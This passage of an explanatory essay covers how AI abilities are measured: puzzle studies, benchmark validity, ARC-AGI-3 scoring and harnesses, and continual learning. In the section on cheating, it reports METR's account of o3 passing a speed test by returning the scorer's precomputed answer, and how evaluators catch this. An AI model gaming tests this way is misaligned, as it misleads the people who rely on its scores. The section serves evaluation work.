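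The Apple researchers replied that the models did no better when the instructions included the method. The same was true of a checkers-jumping puzzle, which is less familiar, needs fewer moves and defeated the models earlier. Output limits alone do not easily explain this. Some of the original river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, so the models failed on them however well they reasoned. The researchers answered that the models had begun to fail before the puzzles became unsolvable.

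*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) supports each side with one puzzle. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of passengers when a solution existed, but they still failed at about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, even when they could give the solution a few moves at a time. Those models did struggle with long procedures, though less than the first experiment suggested. A fundamental limit on reasoning models now looks unlikely, since a proof such as OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes problem is also a long chain of steps in which one error can invalidate the result.

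### Comparing explanation with use

A model may also be able to explain an idea but not apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this failure after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In the paper's example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly identified the mistake.

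Mancoridis and colleagues start from how exams work for people. People misunderstand haikus in only a few common ways. Someone who thinks the second line has eight syllables will get the definition wrong and write bad haikus for the same reason. A few well-chosen questions, which they call a keystone, can therefore rule out the usual misunderstandings. If a model can misunderstand haikus in ways that no person does, it may answer the keystone questions correctly and still get other questions about haikus wrong. The exam would then not be a valid test of the model's understanding, even though it works for people.

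To find out how often this happens, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples of the concept, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The models got about 40% of the production and editing tasks wrong, and a little over a quarter of the recognition tasks. The published failure rate for recognition is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would stand for guessing, which gets half of the yes-or-no answers right.

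These rates would be more informative if they could be compared with those of people who had given equally good definitions. Many people can define the sunk cost fallacy (persisting with something because of what it has already cost) and still fail to spot it in a stranger's account of a quarrel, which is close to what the psychology questions required. Mancoridis and colleagues had no human control group, and instead offered examples of mistakes that they thought no person who understood the concept would make. The rhyme example is convincing, but a few examples can't show how much of the 40% is unique to machines.

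A second experiment avoids part of this problem by checking each model against its own answers. The model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later had to say which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the newer o3-mini scored 0.03, so this inconsistency is not a permanent feature of language models. But a perfect score wouldn't prove understanding, because a model with one firm misconception would get one too.

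### Asking what the questions measure

Even if a model has never seen a test's questions, the test may have low construct validity, meaning that it measures the intended ability poorly. A simple check is to remove a part of the question that should be essential and see whether the model can still answer. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests of combined image and text understanding contain many questions that a model can answer from the image or the text alone. A good score on those questions is not evidence that the model can combine the two.

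To examine how well test makers deal with such problems, Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to assess 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, 32.4% compared models with people, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a reasonable test of school mathematics and question only the use of its score as a measure of "logical reasoning". A similar doubt applies to launch announcements, which often describe a score on one test as a much broader ability.

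Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) looks for hidden abilities in the results themselves. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, used item response theory, a method from psychological testing. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. BenchMIRT extends this to several abilities at once and estimates all the values from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

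Ai2 applied this method to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It found two abilities, which it identified as general reasoning and safety. Most benchmarks measured what their makers intended, but BBQ, a test of social bias, did not. Its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety. One BBQ question concerns a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. A model that loses track of who did what may give a wrong answer that looks like prejudice against old people.

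The "general reasoning" in this study is not evidence of general intelligence. Ai2 chose six benchmarks for reasoning and ten for safety, and notes that the abilities it measured depend on that choice. All the models dated from March 2025 or earlier. Jiang (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warns that such methods can distort conclusions when the set of models is small or their abilities are unusually distributed. A hundred models is a small set for 34,000 questions.

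### Looking for cheating

A system can also earn points by exploiting the scoring rule. For example, a test might require a program that sorts lists, and check it on ten lists. A program that stores the ten answers would pass. Reinforcement learning can encourage this, since exploiting a loophole may earn as high a score as solving the task.

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, described cases of models taking shortcuts on tests. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. It wrote code that found the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated, and returned that answer instead of computing it.

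New questions don't reveal this kind of cheating, because a system that takes answers from the scoring software will do just as well on them. Evaluators have to keep the answers and the scoring software out of the system's reach, read the record of what it did, and check the result with a second test hidden from the system. An eleventh list, for example, would expose the false sorting program. A system that cheats may still have the ability being tested, so evaluators should close the loophole and run the test again.

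Scoring rules can also make a system look worse than it is. Enevoldsen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the scoring program could not find it in the required format. Models used the format 94.5% of the time in German but 77.1% in Marathi, so a model could solve a problem in Marathi and get no credit. That penalty is fair if following instructions is part of the test, but not if the score is meant to measure mathematical ability.

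### Checking the checks

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described AI as a kind of "alien intelligence" in an interview with Quanta Magazine. She proposes that AI researchers borrow methods from the study of babies and animals. Babies and animals can't explain how they reached an answer, and a language model's explanation may be false, so experimenters have to rule out simpler causes by changing one thing at a time.

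Research on babies shows how much checking for shortcuts can matter. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a toy try to climb a hill while one puppet helped it and another pushed it down. Most babies then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kind behaviour. In 2012, other researchers pointed out that the toy had bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, after it was pushed down, babies tended to choose the puppet that had pushed it, so the babies in the first experiment may just have liked the bouncing.

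Tests that seem to expose a machine's weakness need the same scrutiny. Like the bouncing toy, the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic were an accidental difference that could have produced the result on their own. Researchers tend to look harder for such differences when a result surprises them, so someone who expects models to fail is less likely to notice that the altered questions are harder.

People also keep citing old failures after newer models have come out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that people were still discussing the Apple paper when the models in it were about 18 months old. In November 2026, six months after Długosz and colleagues had published their criticism, *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* still cited the Apple paper as a sign that models owe part of their GSM8K scores to memorisation. GPT-4o's mistakes with irrelevant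 remarks are a good reason to give Astra the same questions, but they are not evidence of how Astra would answer them.

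## Testing how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks

New questions of a familiar kind can rule out memorised answers, but the system may have trained on thousands of similar ones. A harder test is to give it a new kind of task and measure how much practice it needs. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, designed the ARC-AGI tests to do this. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, runs them.

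### From grid puzzles to games

A task in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "recolour the largest shape", and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) keeps the format, but its tasks need several steps of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

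For years language models could hardly do these puzzles. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), says their scores on ARC-AGI-1 went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had included the public training puzzles in o3's training. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the foundation's 2025 competition solved 24% of the hidden tasks at a cost of 20 cents each. A year later Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

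ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, and has to find out by trying things, then plan a way to the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

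### Keeping the tasks unfamiliar

ARC Prize restricts the games to what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic understanding of the world that people have from early childhood. This includes knowing that objects persist and bump into one another, shapes have insides and outsides, things fall and bounce, and some things move with a purpose. The games contain no words, digits or conventions such as green for "go". If a game required English or chess, a high score might only show that the player had studied it.

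This restriction limits the knowledge a game requires, but players can still use whatever else they know. Someone who has played hundreds of video games will guess sooner than a novice that a shrinking bar shows how many moves are left, and a language model has read about far more games than anyone has played.

The designers also tried to make the games differ from one another. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. To exclude lucky wins, they required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed more luck on the tutorial levels.

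Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models. Those models run on their developers' computers, so ARC Prize has to send the games there, with a small risk that they leak. The last 55 are for the annual competition, and very few people have access to them.

Developers can still train for hidden tasks if those tasks closely resemble the public ones. They can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically and train on millions of them. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with the first two versions of ARC. Its evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, but the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC. This shows that Gemini had been exposed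 to ARC data, but not how much the data raised its score.

For ARC-AGI-3, the designers made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different rules. They also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, to warn against taking public scores seriously.

### How people did

ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. It paid them a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they finished, and gave them one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. This is why it says humans can solve 100% of the games.

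A typical person can't finish every game in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for each public game, and players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished bp35, one of the hardest. The private games are harder. Players might have finished more games if they had been more patient, since the median unsuccessful attempt lasted under six minutes and they could take at least 20. Even so, "human level" on this test means what a small group can do between them, which is more than most of its members can do alone.

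### Scoring one level

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for a level that the system completes:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline. Suppose four testers completed level 4 of a game in 14, 18, 20 and 30 actions. The baseline is the median, and with an even number of testers ARC Prize takes the slower of the middle two, so h is 20. A system that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 0.64. If it takes 40, it scores 0.25. If it takes 10, the formula gives 4, which is capped at 1.15. Only moves in the game count as actions, however long the system reasons before each one.

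Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21. If the system scored 0.64 on level 4 and matched the baseline on the other five levels, its score for the game would be (17 + 4 × 0.64) / 21, or 93%. If it never finished level 6, it could score at most 15/21, or 71%. The final score is the average over all the games.

A score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on how many actions a system uses as well as how many levels it finishes. A system that finished every level but used twice as many actions as people would score 25%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model when it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. A system that finished every level just inside that limit would score 4%, so a score below 1% must be due mainly to levels the system never finished.

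ARC Prize has revised the baseline once, in April 2026. It changed the baseline from the second-best of about ten first-time players to the median, because one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. It also raised the cap from 1 to 1.15 so that one poor level would lower the overall score less. The changes added about half a percentage point to scores, so they don't explain the rise that followed.

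The median, though, covers only the people who completed the level. Only two people completed the last level of bp35, so the baseline there is the slower player's result, and 12 other players don't affect it. The standard on hard levels is therefore closer to a good player's performance than to an average player's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

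The cap also makes a perfect score slightly less strict than ARC Prize suggests. It wrote in April that 100% means matching or beating the baseline on every level. But in a six-level game, a system with 1.15 on the first five levels could take about 26% more actions than the baseline on the sixth and still get 100%. (The technical report prints a formula that squares the cap too, which would be more lenient. The scoring documentation doesn't.)

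### Scores from March to December 2026

The table shows results on the semi-private games unless otherwise noted. The last column is for tests in which the harness retained the model's reasoning between moves.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.4% | |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | |
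| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.1% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games, OpenAI's test) |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| 4 December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a press account of the foundation's annual results. The account has the wrong year for an earlier competition, but its figure for Chen's winning entry matches the one in EconoTimes.

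When the games came out, ARC Prize took AI scores below 1% as a sign of how far AI was from human adaptability, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. That was a fair reading at the time, but less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7% even with the standard harness. That is above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, and Astra was playing the harder set of games.

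### What the harness changes

OpenAI's staff found Sol's 7.8% puzzling because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. They looked at its attempts and found that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still received a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

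OpenAI reran the public games with two settings changed. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI argues that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and provides them to customers that way. A test that removes the reasoning therefore measures the model in a condition that ChatGPT users rarely encounter. The human comparison supports OpenAI here, because the testers who set the baseline could remember their earlier thinking as they played. A harness that keeps the model's reasoning is closer to those conditions.

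ARC Prize kept its harness minimal for a good reason, to avoid measuring the engineers' intelligence along with the model's. It had seen this problem with a harness that Duke University researchers developed using three public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the model scored 0% on the game bp35 with or without it.

A more recent example is Schema, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and use it to plan. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report about 99% with two Claude models and 95% with Sol, without changing any weights. They reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score. The results are also for the public games, which ARC Prize considers worthless as a measure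 of progress. Still, it is hard to see how Sol could have reached 95% without the ability to understand the games.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a developer did not create for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. OpenAI's two settings meet his criteria, but Schema does not because it was built for these games.

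When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses and promised to publish both kinds of result from then on. The standard harness compares models from different companies by giving each the same simple interface and leaving it to decide what to write down. The other, called the provider adapter, measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. Astra's 99.9% with the adapter is the better guide to what it can do, but the standard scores are a better starting point for comparing it with Claude. In December, Fable 5.2 led the standard scores by nearly 11 points, although GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score with its adapter.

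ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. This is demanding, since a person who forgot every thought they hadn't written down after each move would find most work difficult.

Constantin (2026) makes the opposite claim in the headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The harness accounts for 37 percentage points of the score. But Sol had much the same settings in OpenAI's July test and scored only 38.3%, on easier games, so the settings alone can't produce a score of 99.9%. Without those settings, Astra also did far better than Sol.

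With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, even with reasoning switched off. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the maximum setting, 17.5% at the lowest, and 35.2% with reasoning off. Astra could evidently understand nearly all the games, and its standard score depended largely on how well it kept notes. Oddly, a little reasoning was worse than none. This may be because, with reasoning off, Astra did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps, whereas a small amount of private reasoning was lost. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

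ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that the adapter harness preserves. Even with the standard harness, the model runs on the developer's computers, where the developer could give it extra tools without outsiders knowing. There is no sign that OpenAI did so, but outsiders must partly trust that it didn't.

### The notes Astra wrote

With the standard harness, Astra chose which notes to carry forward and developed a shorthand for them. In one game, where mechanisms of different colours grow and shrink, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Here 8 and 10 stand for colours, and the order of the steps matters. Another note listed the position of the button for each operation, as in "rotate=(49,18)". In a different game, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" meant that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

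ARC Prize had seen other models do this, but thought Astra's notes were unusually precise and packed with information. The notes divide the screen into objects, properties and rules, which a player needs to predict the result of a move it hasn't tried. A list of moves that had worked before would be much less useful on a new level. But Astra scored 98.6% at the same maximum effort when its reasoning was preserved, so its notes must often have left out something it needed.

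ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes. It added programs for combat and moving patrols as each appeared, and another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is a reasonable way to investigate an unknown system, and it is easier to check than private reasoning because anyone can run the programs. But the human testers had no notepad or computer for writing programs, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined work of the model and its tools.

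### Efficiency in actions, money and training

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, taking 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that a machine able to solve the games would still need much more exploration than a person. Brute-force programs do, but the leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to use about as many actions as people.

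The comparison probably favors Astra somewhat. An extra key press took the testers almost no effort, and they earned $5 for finishing a game, however many actions they took. Many people in that position would press keys to see what happens. People penalized for each action might have used fewer. Astra could do a great deal of computing before each move, and none of it counted. However, Astra received each screen as text, which is an awkward way to take in a picture.

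The ranking is different when efficiency is measured in money. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The testers' basic fee came to about $12.78 per game attempted. Including the bonus, and assuming the completion rate for the public games, each game a tester finished cost about $35, so Astra was roughly ten times as expensive as people. The standard harness cost more, at $26,098, and scored lower. ARC Prize also estimated the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain at less than a tenth of a cent per game, but comparing that with a commercial price is unfair because the price also covers chips and staff.

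Cheaper systems are catching up. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access, so the run must have cost far less than $18,817. For each game, the agent tried short sequences of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. However, the system was designed for this competition. Frieder attributes its success to many separate choices in design and training, and the running cost doesn't include the human work behind them.

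Measuring efficiency by actions or money leaves out the preparation each player had before the games. Astra had its training text, while the testers had brains that evolution had prepared for handling objects and a childhood of doing so, and nobody has a common unit for the two. Astra learns the rules of a new game from less experience of that game than most people need, but this doesn't show that it is the more efficient learner overall, because much of the learning may have happened in training.

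### Small programs that solve ARC puzzles

Other systems are very small and start with almost no prior training. ARC Prize gave its 2025 paper award to the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with about seven million weights that improves its answer in repeated passes. It solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. Another prizewinner, CompressARC, trains a new network on each puzzle, using no other data, and solved at least 20% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network, trained from scratch in an hour and a half, that also solved 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

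AlexNot uses no neural networks. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it looks for the shortest program that reproduces the example grids. It repeatedly changes candidate programs, keeps the better ones, and uses built-in pattern detectors to decide what to try. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each. Faisal reports that in December 2026 a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard.

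None of these programs could answer a letter or plan a journey. Their scores show that a system can make real progress on ARC-AGI-2 without general intelligence in any ordinary sense, especially when its designers choose the patterns it looks for. A score of 10% or even 35% is weak evidence of generality by itself. Judging generality also requires knowing what else the system can do and how much of the solution came from its designers.

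The same objection is weaker against Astra's result. The small programs remain far from 90%, and most of them can't play the games at all. Special-purpose systems led an early trial of ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, when the winner scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and explored until it happened to win. The squared penalty for extra actions lowers the scores of systems that explore this way. Astra also writes software and proves theorems, so it isn't only a puzzle program.

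### What passing the test shows

ARC Prize does not treat Astra's score as proof of AGI because the games have a narrow format and fixed goals, and are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player can therefore learn what a button does from one careful experiment. A doctor learns much less from giving one patient a new drug, because the patient might have recovered anyway. The games also show when a player has completed a level, while a manager may not know for years whether a decision was right.

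OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after Sol's training data ended. The game involves a lot of chance, and its format is very different from that of ARC's games. But it is a sequel, so Sol may have known a good deal about the original, and a single win is only weak evidence.

Astra's result casts doubt on an argument that ARC Prize made in April. The foundation wrote that AI models' reasoning was tied to what they already knew and that they still depended on training for specific tasks, which it called a key reason they fell short of AGI. If OpenAI did not train Astra on similar games, Astra learned dozens of new sets of rules quickly without training for them, and the argument is wrong at least for small deterministic worlds. If OpenAI did train it on many imitation games, the argument could still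 hold, because the private games would be less unfamiliar than their designers intended.

The score can't distinguish these two possibilities. OpenAI could help by publishing which games Astra trained on. An outside group could also build games in a format no developer has seen, perhaps with sound, hidden information or rules that change halfway through. It could then test models and people on them before releasing any examples. If Astra still learned about as fast as people did, practice on imitation ARC games would be a poor explanation.

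## Testing whether a system keeps what it learns

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a system learns a new game, but a person in a new job keeps learning for months. Continual learning means gaining lasting new skills after deployment while keeping old ones. A deployed language model's weights normally stay fixed, so the model loses what it learned in one session unless the surrounding software has stored it.

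### Patel's objection

In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), host Dwarkesh Patel argued that it's so hard to get humanlike work out of language models because they don't keep what they learn. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools from them to tidy transcripts and find clips for his show. He rated the results five out of ten and kept hiring people, because people improve. His editors noticed small things, thought about what his audience liked and changed how they worked. With a model, he could only rewrite the instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one a longer set of written notes.

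Patel grants that models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs but became good after he showed it his own versions. In the next session, the model kept none of what it had learned.

Patel added another argument in December 2025, which a forum reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying to train models in particular skills, such as using Excel. He wrote that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. But the training might still be worthwhile even if models could learn on the job, because a developer can train a model once and copy the result to millions of users, which may be cheaper than having every copy learn Excel separately.

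Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, says of today's assistants in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that "their weights never change," and he finds it strange to expect doctoral-level expertise from something that has stopped learning. He argues that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's knowledge is always a rough approximation that it must keep adjusting to its surroundings. In an earlier interview, *Richard Sutton*, Patel objected that a model working on a maths problem can notice a bad approach and switch to another. Sutton answered that unexpected events don't change the model. Such events leave its weights unchanged, but they do change its context and therefore what it does next.

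Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's essay, thought the gap between models and people was a matter of degree. In his view, models are worse than people at judging whether their own work went well, and they learn less from each attempt. He also thought simple extra training would solve Patel's podcasting problem, though nobody had made this easy for customers to do.

### Where a system can store what it learns

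Suppose an editor tells an AI assistant on Monday never to cut a guest's jokes. The correction could affect Tuesday's work in several ways.

- **In-context learning.** If Monday's session is still open, the correction is in the context window and the assistant can follow it.
- **Notes and files.** The assistant writes "keep guests' jokes" in a file, and the harness puts the file in the window on Tuesday.
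- **Retrieval.** When there are too many notes for the window, a search program picks the ones that seem relevant. The correction helps only if the search finds it.
- **Compaction.** The correction lasts only if it gets into the summary of Monday's session. Patel found that the coding agent Claude Code often undid hard-won improvements after losing the reasons for them this way.
- **Weight updates during use.** A training program adjusts the weights to fit Monday's corrections. The assistant then keeps the jokes with no reminder in its window. Often the program trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights.
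- **Periodic retraining.** The developer collects experience from many users and trains a new version on it. One of the authors of the scenario *AI 2027*, also replying to Patel, imagined such runs becoming weekly and then daily.

According to *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), developers don't update a large model's weights after every session because it would be far too expensive and because training on a handful of recent conversations tends to damage the model's general abilities. Frequent updates are easier for narrower products. The makers of the code editor Cursor said in September 2025 that they were training its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accepted, and releasing new versions throughout the day. But that model learns from its users as a group, unlike an assistant that learns about one particular user.

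### Catastrophic forgetting

New training can damage old abilities because the same weights serve many tasks. For example, a courier might use a model with two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. The model sets the price of an ordinary delivery at a and an urgent one at a + b.

A courier first trains a pricing model on urgent deliveries, which cost €10. The model calculates that price by adding two weights, a and b, and training raises each to 5. The courier then trains the model on ordinary deliveries, which cost €2. Only a affects that price, so a falls to 2 and b stays at 5. The model now prices an urgent delivery at €7, although nobody gave it a new urgent price.

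Setting a to 2 and b to 8 would get both prices right, and training on a mixture of the two kinds of delivery would find those values. In a large network, the same effect can ruin an old skill. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples into the new training helps, but the developer needs examples of everything the model should still be able to do.

Sutton says the problem is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, his group's method of repeatedly resetting a few little-used units in a network. The group's main published experiments with the method, from 2024, tested whether networks stayed able to learn new things, which is a different problem from keeping old knowledge.

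A system can also forget when its weights don't change. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) let an AI system rewrite its own harness after reviewing its attempts at software tasks. On 50 bug-fixing tasks, one such method raised the success rate from 82% to 94%. After five more rounds of rewriting for adding new features, the success rate on the bugs fell to 32%. When the later rounds were for writing tests instead, it fell close to zero.

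Most of the failures came from checks that the system had added for the new job. For example, a harness tuned for writing tests might block any submission that isn't a test, including bug fixes. This is a milder kind of forgetting than the courier's, because the model can still fix bugs and someone can find the rule in the harness and remove it. But an employee who learned to write tests wouldn't need a colleague's help to go back to fixing bugs.

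Chen and colleagues found a similar conflict in an agent that handles customers' requests. In the first batch of tasks, the agent had to ask for missing information. In the next batch nothing was missing, and unnecessary questions lowered its score. A method that rewrites the agent's instructions raised the agent's score on the first kind of task by 15.5 percentage points, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained after the second batch. Another method, which accepts a change only if it improves results on a set of check tasks, kept its whole gain on the first batch but ended up two points below its starting score on the second. A person would probably learn to ask only when something is missing, which works for both batches.

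### Measurements over many tasks

To measure learning, an evaluator has to separate it from the ability a system had at the start. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) does this by running each system twice, once with its memory and once without. It uses six kinds of work, including sales forecasting and poker. In another, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with disguised column names and prices that are sometimes in cents and sometimes in dollars. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for running fewer. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so some of what it has learned is out of date.

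The measure of learning is

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The gain from memory is the improvement in a system's score divided by the most it could have improved. A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, with its entire history in the context window, and 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and stick to it despite feedback.

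Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems, but their results vary by model. GPT-5.4 gained about 20% both with its full history and with a retrieval system called Mem0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad. Keeping the full history also works only while it fits in the context window, and these tasks are much shorter than a year in a job. The maximum score may be out of reach, since even a perfect learner has to explore the database at first. The published ranking also has no human scores, so 25% doesn't mean a quarter of what a person would learn.

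*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) directly compares stored notes with changed weights. The researchers give their system 25 kinds of ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, eight times each, with gaps long enough for it to have moved on to other things. The grids are new each time, so the system can reuse an old rule but not an old answer. It loses one point for each example it requests, one for each wrong answer, and 16 for failing a puzzle. Afterwards the researchers freeze the system and test it on 100 new grids with familiar rules and 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules. The table shows how many fewer points it lost than a copy whose memory they wiped before every puzzle.

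| What the system kept | Qwen3.5-9B, familiar rules | Qwen3.5-9B, new rules | GLM-5.3 Flash, familiar rules | GLM-5.3 Flash, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% | 25% | 0% |
| Notes, with expert advice on what to keep | 3% | About 0% | 74% | 7% |
| Every example it had paid for | 37% | −1% | 44% | −2% |
| One tested program per rule | 65% | 3% | 81% | 5% |
| Trained weights | 57% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |

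When left to take their own notes, both models did worse than a program that only stored the examples. This was partly because of the harness. GLM wrote down a rule for every kind of puzzle, but the harness showed it only six notes at a time and selected them without information about the next puzzle. The right rule was among them on 40 of 154 occasions. The newer GPT-6 Luna also showed no measurable savings in any of three harnesses until the researchers told it what to store. It then saved 62 to 72% on familiar rules.

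Only the trained weights clearly helped with new rules. Qwen had a good teacher in that experiment, because it was trained to imitate what GLM would have done in its place. But when both models had expert advice, GLM's notes saved Qwen 34% on familiar rules but nothing measurable on new ones. Part of the improvement from training was Qwen learning to use the harness. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles with the harness and 31 without it. After training, it solved about 50 with the harness, more than the 31 it had solved without it, so it had also become better at the puzzles.

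### A system that learns through files

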